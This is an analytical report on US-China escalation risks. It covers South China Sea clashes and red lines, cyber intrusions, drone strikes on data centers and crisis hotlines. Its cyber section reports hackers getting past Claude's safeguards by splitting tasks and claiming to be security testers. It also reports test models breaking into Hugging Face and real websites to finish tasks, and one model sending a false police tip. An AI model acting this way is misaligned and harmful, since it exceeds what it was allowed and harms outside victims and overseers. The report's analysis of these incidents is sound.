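| Measure | What it provides | What a coast guard crew can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard Law, 2021 | Allows force, including weapons, against foreigners who infringe China's rights at sea | Driving off a Philippine ship is policing |
| Detention rules, June 2024 | Let officers hold foreigners suspected of illegal entry for up to 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases | Seizing a crew is an arrest |
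| Scarborough baselines, November 2024 | Fix the lines from which China measures a 12-mile territorial sea around the shoal | A Filipino boat that comes close has entered China |
| Scarborough nature reserve, September 2025 | Protects about 3,500 hectares of the reef | Fishing there is an environmental offense |

China's Coast Guard Law applies in "waters under China's jurisdiction" but does not define their limits. On December 5, 2026, a Chinese ship used water cannon on a Philippine coast guard vessel east of Dongsha, an atoll that Taiwan governs. By China's account, the vessel had dangerously approached a Chinese research ship. Global Times' *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (2026) quotes a spokesman who cited the law and called the operation lawful and professional.

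China announced the baselines two days after President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed a law defining the Philippines' own maritime zones, so both governments were making claims that week. The nature reserve looks like the most artificial of the four measures, because the tribunal found in 2016 that Chinese boats had severely damaged reefs in the area by digging up giant clams, and that China had tolerated it.

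A domestic statute does not settle how international law classifies an act. In 2007, a tribunal held that Suriname had threatened force when its navy ordered an oil rig out of disputed waters, although Suriname called this law enforcement. The law-enforcement label matters more in the first hours of a crisis. If the Philippines sent a warship against what China calls a police patrol, it could look like the side that militarized the dispute. Coralluzzo and De Ninno think the stronger state in such contests often tries to provoke that response.

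### Two accounts of one shoal

In 1999 the Philippines deliberately ran an old warship, the BRP *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal, and a small group of marines has lived aboard ever since. The ship is a tripwire much like the Western garrison in Berlin, with the same weakness that China can cut off its supplies without attacking it.

China holds that Manila changed the status quo by stealth. Global Times' *Teodoro charges at China with a paper shield* (2026) asserts Chinese sovereignty over the shoal and calls the ship "illegally 'grounded'" and the demand to remove it legitimate. Chinese officials add that the Philippines once promised to tow the ship away, which Manila denies. The complaint about stealth is partly fair, because the grounding was a fait accompli. But the grounding came four years after China occupied nearby Mischief Reef, and the tribunal's ruling leaves China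 without a territorial claim to the shoal.

Manila answers Chinese pressure mostly with publicity. Since 2023 it has taken journalists on its patrols and released video of clashes, often within hours. Cepeda (2026), in *Gilberto Teodoro shows Manila’s sharpest weapon against China isn’t a warship*, describes this openness, together with closer defense ties to Japan and others, as a way to give China more to lose by applying pressure, though words alone cannot stop Chinese ships.

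The Philippine government also continues to draw attention to the 2016 arbitral award. Defense Secretary Gilberto Teodoro celebrated its tenth anniversary with residents of Pag-asa, a disputed island (Mangosing, 2026, *Teodoro marks 10th year of Arbitral Court win in Pag-asa island*). Philippine officials have discussed a second case over damage to coral reefs.

Publicity makes it harder for China to deny what its crews do, but if a Filipino died on camera, Marcos could not play the death down. In the Korean War, by contrast, secrecy helped Washington and Moscow contain their air war.

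### "Killed by a willful act"

At a security conference in Singapore on May 31, 2024, an audience member asked Marcos whether China would cross a red line if its coast guard killed a Filipino sailor. Marcos replied that if a willful act killed any Filipino citizen, that would be "very, very close to what we define as an act of war", and that the Philippines would "respond accordingly". According to ABC 17 News, he added that he believed the country's treaty partners held the same standard. Palawan Daily News' *Marcos warns of act of war over killings in Philippine waters* quotes him as saying that a death would be "crossing the Rubicon" and "almost certainly" a red line.

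A death is easy to recognize, so this criterion is clearer than most. The rest of the statement is vaguer. Marcos described such a death as "very close" to an act of war without calling it one, and "respond accordingly" does not commit him to any particular response. The Presidential Communications Office reported the speech under the assurance that the government would first exhaust all legal remedies.

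"Willful" is the hardest word to apply. Marcos spoke of a willful act that kills, which is broader than a willful killing. If a Chinese captain rammed a boat on purpose and a sailor drowned, the act would be willful even if the captain had meant only to turn the boat around. Beijing would surely call it an accident and would probably blame the Filipinos for it.

His claim about treaty partners is also doubtful. The Mutual Defense Treaty of 1951 commits the United States and the Philippines to act if either suffers an armed attack in the Pacific, the graver kind of force that permits self-defense. Washington applies the treaty to attacks on Philippine forces, public vessels and aircraft, including in the South China Sea (Oliquino, 2026, *US reaffirms ‘ironclad’ defense commitment to Philippines amid China tensions*). A fisherman on his own boat falls outside these categories, so his death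 could cross Marcos's line without triggering the treaty.

### The clash of June 2024

The test came 17 days later, on June 17, two days after China's detention rules took effect. Philippine navy sailors in inflatable boats were bringing supplies to the *Sierra Madre* when Chinese coast guards carrying knives, axes and sticks rammed and boarded the boats. The coast guards punctured the boats and took the sailors' rifles, which were packed in cases, and one Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

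Marcos's executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, said four days later that the clash was probably "a misunderstanding or an accident" and that Manila was not ready to call it an armed attack. Teodoro then disputed that it was an accident, calling it an aggressive and illegal use of force. Marcos said that China had acted deliberately but that the clash was not an armed attack, because nobody had fired or pointed a gun. Washington condemned the Chinese action and repeated its treaty commitment, but did not call the clash an armed attack either.

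Marcos's reason is legally weak. An axe is a weapon, and the legal test is an operation's scale and effects, not whether someone used a gun. The better legal argument is that a brief fight with one serious injury was too small to qualify as an armed attack. That argument also fails under Washington's broader view of self-defense, which would have allowed a proportionate use of force if Teodoro's description was right.

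The choice was mainly political. Neither ally wanted to fight China over a resupply run, and because nobody had died, neither had to explain why Marcos's warning did not apply.

In July China and the Philippines reached what Manila called a provisional understanding on supplies for the ship, and the first delivery under it went through peacefully that month. The two governments never published the text. China said the understanding required advance notice and on-site inspection, but the Philippines denied having agreed to either. The secrecy probably helped, since each government could tell its public that it had conceded nothing. The understanding also set aside the question of who owns or controls the shoal and covered only food, water and replacement crews.

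### New clashes in 2025 and 2026

Deliveries to the *Sierra Madre* became calmer, but violence continued elsewhere. In August 2025, a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coast guard cutter while both were chasing a Philippine coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal. The impact crushed the cutter's bow, where video had shown crew members shortly before. China did not say whether anyone had died. That December, Chinese water cannon injured three Filipino fishermen near Sabina Shoal.

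In June 2026, the Chinese and Philippine navies faced each other near Scarborough Shoal. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) treats the encounter as unusual because coast guards normally handle such confrontations.

On July 20, 2026, Chinese and Philippine personnel fought beside the *Sierra Madre*. According to Interaksyon's *Chinese coast guard struck navy sailor in South China Sea encounter* (2026), the Philippine military said that eight Chinese personnel had approached the ship to take pictures, and that one of them hit a sailor on the head with a wooden baton when two navy boats tried to drive them off. Dang (2026), in *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal*, gives the Chinese account, in which the Filipinos rammed the Chinese boat head-on and struck first with oars and long sticks, and the Chinese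 then took "reciprocal countermeasures". A 25-second video released by the Philippine military shows the baton blow but is too short to settle who started the fight.

Each government summoned the other's ambassador, a step that Interaksyon describes as uncommon (*Philippines, China summon each other's envoys over South China Sea incident*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a US Coast Guard vessel helped rescue the injured sailor (Chi, *Rubio cites US Coast Guard role after Ayungin baton attack*, 2026). The United States, whose defense treaty covers the Philippines, was thus close enough to take part in the aftermath. Within days the Chinese and Philippine coast guards clashed again at Scarborough Shoal, where China used water cannon while its military held drills near Hainan (Wang, *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes*, 2026).

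The understanding on supplies has weakened since then. In September, Manila accused China of obstructing a delivery. AsiaOne's *China's coast guard monitors the Philippines resupplying vessel at disputed shoal* (2026) reports that China let the next delivery through on October 21 and said only that it had monitored it.

Two days later Teodoro added a second red line. Philippine media had reported, without confirmation, that China was considering ten measures, including cutting oil and fertilizer supplies and removing the *Sierra Madre*. Teodoro said that using force against the ship would be an act of war and that boarding it could trigger the defense treaty with the United States. He then said that an act of war does not necessarily create a state of war, which only the president and Congress could declare. Global Times mocked this as a retreat.

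The distinction is sensible because it gives Manila time to choose a response. The new line is also easier to apply than the president's because it depends only on whether Chinese personnel are on the ship, so nobody has to guess what they intended. However, it does not cover a blockade, which would put no Chinese personnel on board.

### Why nobody has crossed the line, and what an accident could do

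No Chinese crew is publicly known to have killed a Filipino in these clashes since Marcos set his red line. The simplest explanation is that the crews use water cannon, batons and hulls, which can kill but usually don't, and which a captain can stop using at any moment. China was already using such tools before Marcos set the line, which suggests that he marked a limit China had its own reasons to keep.

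The alliance gives China a reason to avoid killing Filipino sailors. A death could bring in the United States, while injuries have so far brought condemnation and a new statement of support. It is hard to tell how much of China's restraint comes from the alliance, because China would probably use mild tools against a weak neighbor anyway if they worked. Having a death as the visible threshold may have mattered most in Manila, where it let Marcos treat the lost thumb and the baton blow as serious without treating them as war.

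The same criterion, that the act be willful, would work against Marcos after an accident. If the destroyer in the August 2025 collision had hit the Philippine ship instead and drowned five of its crew, he would have had to decide within days whether the act was willful, while video of it spread across the country. If he said no, China might conclude that his red line meant little. If he said yes, he would have to respond and ask the United States for help, though American lawyers might judge the case differently. Cepeda notes that better relations between the United States and China could leave the Philippines more exposed.

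Still, a death would not have to lead to war. In May 2013, Philippine coast guards shot dead a Taiwanese fisherman in waters that both sides claimed. Taiwan stopped hiring Filipino workers and held naval exercises. The Philippines apologized, Taiwan lifted the sanctions that August, and a Philippine court later convicted eight of the coast guards of homicide. Because China describes its actions at sea as law enforcement, it could likewise punish an officer for exceeding his orders without conceding anything about sovereignty. But it might not, since it has blamed the Philippines for almost every clash so far.

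### Legal claims over chips and models

Governments already use law to constrain each other's AI industries. American export rules cover some chips made abroad with American technology, and China has used export controls on rare-earth minerals as pressure. Either state could go further and, for example, criminalize training a powerful model on smuggled chips or stolen code, then describe disabling the foreign servers used for the training as enforcement. This might make officials more willing to approve the operation, as the Coast Guard Law may make Chinese captains more willing to act, but it would not make the operation lawful abroad.

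The restraints seen in the South China Sea would be weaker in a contest involving cyberattacks. Malicious code may keep spreading after it has served its purpose, whereas a captain can shut off a water cannon when a boat turns around. The victim of a cyberattack may also lack the quick evidence of harm available at sea, where cameras and witnesses show within hours whether anyone has died.

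## Cyber intrusions and attacks on data centers

A frontier AI project needs data centers, steady power and water, and secure networks. By December 2026, Chinese hackers had broken into American utilities, other intruders had used AI to do much of their work, and Iran, Russia and Ukraine had attacked commercial data centers with drones or missiles. The owners have confirmed many of these incidents, but the only evidence for others comes from an accuser or from the attacker's own boasts.

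### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four close allies disclosed that Chinese state hackers had entered American infrastructure networks. Some of the networks were on Guam, a Pacific island whose bases would matter in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft called the group Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, American agencies confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and said the hackers had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

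The hackers typically entered through flaws in routers and firewalls, stole administrators' passwords, and then worked with tools already installed on the machines, a technique known as living off the land. They left very little malicious code for antivirus software to find, and a stolen password may still work after the owner has fixed the original flaw. According to the security company Dragos, the hackers stayed inside a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days and collected information about how the local grid was laid out and run.

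American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, because its targets included places like town water departments, which hold little information worth stealing. Officials call this pre-positioning. Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, was by contrast ordinary espionage on a very large scale. Its hackers entered American phone companies and collected call records and some conversations.

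Volt Typhoon's break-ins are well established, but their purpose has to be inferred, because a foothold in a network looks the same whether or not the intruder means to use it. The inference is still a good one. Nobody has publicly reported a blackout or water failure caused by the group.

CSIS used an AI agent to play China in its Red Kraken game, and in the first move the agent attacked West Coast ports during a crisis over Taiwan. The attack disrupted the ports for three to five days, a pattern that CSIS likened to Volt Typhoon's preparations. This gained China time, because American troops and munitions had to wait while officials worked out whether the attack was a signal or the start of a war. An intruder with similar access to a power company could shut down an AI data center, and officials would face the same doubt.

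### A hint about Taiwan, and China's own accusations

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks linking the hacking of American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning.

China may also have used the Volt Typhoon footholds in American networks to deter the United States. A hidden foothold can't deter anyone, but once the victim has found it, a hint is enough to turn it into a threat. The evidence that China gave such a hint is thin, since it consists of unnamed American officials' interpretations of ambiguous remarks. Beijing publicly denies the intrusions, and China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued in 2024 that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story to win larger budgets and discredit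 China.

China also accuses the United States of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and had attacked the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years inside the computer networks of the center that keeps the country's official time, which banks, power grids and telephone networks rely on. The ministry said the agency had used 42 hacking tools. Washington has not confirmed either accusation.

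Such accusations are plausible. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA broke into servers at Huawei, which now makes China's leading AI chips. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid. Both powers probably do some of what they accuse each other of, but there is much better public evidence of Chinese footholds in American utilities than of American footholds in Chinese ones.

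### Intrusions run by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers.

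Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. China denied involvement. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others check its account. Anthropic has strong evidence of what the model did, because it could read the hackers' requests, but outsiders will find it harder to judge the evidence of who sent them.

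*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early July 2026, intruders ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. The agents mapped 21 systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied over 2,500 staff records, then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and some Taiwanese energy firms. The intruders had again told the model that this was an authorized test. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible, and the Israeli firm that analyzed the attack couldn't tell which model the agents used.

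In August, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and write malicious code. Anyone can download and run an open model. A company that runs a model on its own servers may notice misuse and warn the victims, as Anthropic did, but nobody can monitor a copy on a hacker's own machine. Lee adds that Chinese AI companies do not report crimes committed with their products.

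Conventional hacking operations are easier to break up. On August 26, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a relay network. A Chinese contractor group had operated both since 2018, and its clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. The scanner's many machines connected to a few central domains, so American officials knew what to seize.

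### Could AI make cyberattacks decisive?

These intrusions mostly stole information. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that governments have long described cyberweapons as strategic but have almost always used them for small, tactical purposes. He gives three reasons: attackers can't predict effects with confidence, secrecy rules complicate planning, and there are too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to ease all three limits, the shortage of experts most of all.

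More capacity could greatly help an attacker who must hit several targets at once. Suppose an attacker must disable ten power stations at the same time and has an 80 percent chance at each. The chance that all ten attacks succeed is only 11 percent. If AI lets the attacker prepare three independent ways into each station, that chance rises to 92 percent. But the attempts may not be independent, since a defender who notices one may close off the others.

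The Taiwanese case supports Sulmeyer's argument about capacity, because eight agents did in four days work that would have taken a skilled team longer. It provides no evidence on the harder problem of predicting an attack's effects. Copying personnel files requires access, while causing a planned blackout also requires knowing how unfamiliar equipment will behave when it fails. None of the AI-run intrusions described here is known to have shut anything down.

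Lonergan and Lonergan cite slow preparation as one reason for the lack of cyber escalation. If agents cut preparation from months to days, a government could decide on an attack during a crisis and carry it out before the crisis ended.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to CSIS, the models had found an internet connection, then used stolen credentials together with previously unknown software flaws. They did this to complete their assigned test task.

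Anthropic published a similar admission on October 9. During tests and internal use, Claude had done things nobody intended on real websites, including those of US government agencies. Usually it had found a way around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal tests. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police objected that it had taken two months for anyone to detect this and tell them.

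The victim of an accidental intrusion by an AI could easily blame a government. Investigators have long taken the use of unknown flaws as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state, because such flaws are expensive to find. Suppose states are behind 90 of every 100 intrusions that use them. If AI accidents add another 20, the states' share falls to 75 percent. An investigator who still assumes 90 percent will be overconfident, and the error will grow as accidents become more common.

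The trail would also mislead investigators. Hugging Face is an American company, so OpenAI's accident was awkward but not an international incident. If the models had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, officials in Beijing would have traced the attack to a leading American developer. OpenAI would have truthfully explained that it was only a test, but that would have sounded like a cover story, since the hackers told the models the same thing in 2025 and in the attack on Taiwan.

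OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing these cases, since the victims might never have worked out what happened. But a government under attack may have to respond within hours, and the false tip wasn't discovered for two months. A US–China channel for reporting AI incidents would help only after the developer noticed what its own system had done. Tracing an intrusion to a rival's AI company is therefore no longer good evidence that the rival's government ordered it.

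### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS rents computing to other organizations, and Small Wars Journal reports that the strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payment services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, from DeepLearning.AI, calls this possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war.

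*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) recounts how the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and how water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The disruption stayed local, whereas some earlier software failures at AWS caused outages around the world. Amazon groups its data centers into physically separate zones within about 100 kilometers of each other, so that others can take over if one fails. This works well against a fire or a flood, but an enemy can hit several sites in the same week.

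Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* notes that on September 15, the company said it had permanently lost the customer data stored in one of its UAE zones and in all of its Bahrain zones. It was still trying to recover data in two other UAE zones. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups.

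Iran has claimed more hits on data centers than anyone has confirmed. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* and Kamiar's *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) report later claims by the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that carried out the attacks. After one of these claims, Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company's facility. Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims it has hit Oracle data center in Dubai* says the company was reportedly a telecommunications firm that hosts equipment for AWS. In March, Amazon had acknowledged damage at only one site in Bahrain, so the loss of data in every zone there suggests that some of the later claims may be true.

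### Russia, Ukraine and Yandex

In late September, Russia began hitting data centers in Kyiv. The company Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites, but another, Cosmonova, had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Russia's defense ministry said the data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. The next day, the ministry jokingly called the attacks a "mandatory digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026).

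Ukraine retaliated on October 8, 9 and 11 with drone attacks on three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine's air campaign had not included data centers before. Two of the three sites stopped working entirely, and the third lost part of its equipment.

Yandex had prepared for a smaller failure. It regularly practiced shutting down one data center and shifting the work to the other five. If all six were the same size, losing one would raise the load on each of the others by 20 percent, and losing two would raise it by 50 percent. Losing three would double it, and few companies pay for that much spare capacity.

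Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Russians could not call taxis, read their email or use money they kept with Yandex. It also reports trouble with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes, and outages in Kazakhstan, Armenia, Serbia and other countries. An attack on a data center can therefore endanger people far away, even when no one is inside. On October 14, Ukrainian drones struck a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The regional governor said the attack killed one person and damaged homes, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes a Sberbank data center in Russia* (2026).

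By November, Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The rest, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, is permanently lost, but customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

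The table separates what owners or local authorities confirmed in these attacks from what the attackers said.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What the owner or local authorities confirmed | What the attacker said |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Damage at three sites | Iran later accused US technology firms of supplying data for assassinations |
| April | Oracle in Dubai, Amazon in Bahrain | A fire at a company in Bahrain; nothing in Dubai | Iran had "destroyed" the Amazon site |
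| July 21 | Amazon's main site in Bahrain | No immediate response | Cruise missiles had destroyed it |
| September 25–26 | Two data centers in Kyiv | Damage at one, a shutdown at the other | The sites processed military intelligence |
| October 8–11 | Three Yandex sites | Two halted, one partly disabled | It was retaliation for Russian strikes |

### Were these attacks on AI?

All of these strikes took place during wars that had already begun, and none was an attempt to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran was responding to a bombing campaign, and Russia and Ukraine had been at open war for more than four years. The strikes therefore cannot show whether bombing a data center would start a war between countries at peace.

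At least some of Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers were relevant to AI. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presents the Sberbank strike as an attempt to hold back Russian AI, and Yandex trained models on three supercomputers at the sites Ukraine hit. But Russia is far from the AI frontier. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia lags the United States and China by as much as three to five years. He expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

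Martin also expected the strikes to set Russian AI back further, because the supercomputers run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ten days after he wrote that, news came that Yandex had moved all three machines to a new location. Evidently enough of them survived to be worth moving, but nobody has said when they will run at full capacity again.

This is the best evidence so far of what an air attack would do to an AI project. Drones can halt work at a large site within a night, and repairs take months, but the strikes do not reliably destroy the chips, let alone a model with copies elsewhere. A government that bombed a rival's data center to stop a project might delay it by some months, or less if the rival had spare computing capacity, and would have committed an open act of war. For a saboteur under MAIM, the delay would not justify that unless a few months would decide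 the race.

### Data centers as ordinary targets

Three governments attacked data centers in 2026, setting the kind of precedent that, in Schelling's account, makes an act of war ordinary. Each could offer a military or retaliatory reason, and such reasons are becoming easier to find as armed forces rent commercial computing. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, and that the military did not say whether Iran's attacks had affected it. In a war over Taiwan, a planner in Beijing or Washington who wanted to bomb the other side's AI data centers could probably find a legal basis for doing so.

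The most important limit for AI, the one against physically destroying a rival's data centers in peacetime, still holds. The wartime strikes on data centers weaken it somewhat, because officials now have examples of how such an attack is done and what it achieves. Officials might also be wrongly reassured because no wider war followed these strikes. The attackers and their main enemies were already fighting, so there was much less room to escalate.

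Governments also threaten data centers to coerce their opponents. On April 3, an IRGC general threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a planned AI site for OpenAI and others, if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants. In October, Iranian officials said that AI facilities and undersea internet cables in the Gulf could be targets if the war intensified again. According to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that Tehran wants Gulf governments and American executives to fear for their investments and press Trump to hold back.

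Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so the threat to cables is weaker than it sounds. The threat to data centers, however, has already affected plans in the UAE. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the country was revising its plan for five gigawatts of AI computing. The original plan was a single campus of ten square miles. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace it.

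## Hotlines and agreements on limits between rivals

No agreement specifically protected the data centers that Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked in 2026, but rivals have agreed in writing to other limits and kept some of them for decades. Most of these agreements are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that reduce secrecy or misreading without limiting arms.

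### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at dangerously close range. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Its main rules were:

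- Ships that shadow the other navy must stay far enough away not to endanger it.
- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each navy must normally give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans preferred to leave the distance to each captain's judgment. The two navies also agreed to annual reviews of the agreement, where officers met in private, went through the past year's incidents and complained to their counterparts. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

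By one published estimate, serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. The figures are rough because the navies published much less than they knew about these encounters. Better relations in the early 1970s could explain part of the drop, but the number was still low in 1983, when relations were terrible, which is decent evidence that the rules helped. The rules did not settle disputes over whose waters a ship was in. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea that Moscow said had no right to be there.

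The US-Soviet naval agreement banned particular acts that a captain could recognize from the bridge, but did not define what would start a war. Both navies had ships and crews to lose. The United States and China have similar arrangements, including regular maritime safety talks that date from 1998. China suspended those talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed in 2024. Beijing has been willing to withdraw from such talks over other disputes, which Washington and Moscow mostly avoided doing.

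### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. They also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline for cases that stalled.

The best-known data came from the security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It counted about 60 break-ins by these groups under way in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it.

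Observers disagree about the cause. Some credit American pressure, since the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and the White House threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. Others credit Xi's own reforms, because he was reorganizing the army and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. A third group thinks the hacking became harder to detect as the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. All three explanations could be true, and FireEye's data cannot distinguish between them.

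By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and prosecutors had charged hackers they linked to the ministry with a long campaign against technology companies. China denied it. Most likely, the promise somewhat prolonged a decline in hacking that was already under way, and the threat of sanctions did at least as much as the promise itself.

The promise also depended on the reason for a theft, which outsiders can't observe. A stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and an aircraft company. This problem would be worse for AI, since a government could use a stolen frontier model for commerce, espionage and weapons research at once.

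### Calls that nobody answered

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on the island with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls.

The two countries have since added a direct line between their defense ministries. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, and China refused. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia, had complained in 2021 that the few times Washington had used a hotline to China, it rang for hours in an empty room.

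Chinese officers may leave hotline calls unanswered less because of poor equipment than because they have no authority to talk until the party's leaders have agreed on a position. Some Chinese analysts also think that a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder near China's coast by making their patrols less risky. On that view, China deliberately leaves calls unanswered to keep those forces nervous.

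Calls have sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared a US attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. Both sides wanted that call, but a hotline is least reliable when one government thinks it gains from the other's uncertainty, and crises are also most dangerous then.

In September 2026, China and the US agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

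### AI talks from Beijing to Shenzhen

When President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, AI was among the subjects people hoped they would settle. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw only "uncertain promise" in the new consultation channels. A Fudan University analysis (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

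Trade negotiators took the next step. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 for what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials had already held separate talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under Biden.

Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

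| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, not only for systems far better than people. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Beijing kept the old one. The difference is probably only branding, but it would matter if an official argued that an accident involved ordinary software and so fell outside the agreement.

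One reported near miss shows how easily that argument could arise. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN story that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst realized that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has tied the episode to the new channel. The boarding could have led to a fight even though no AI system attacked anything, and nobody has said whether such an error would count as an "incident".

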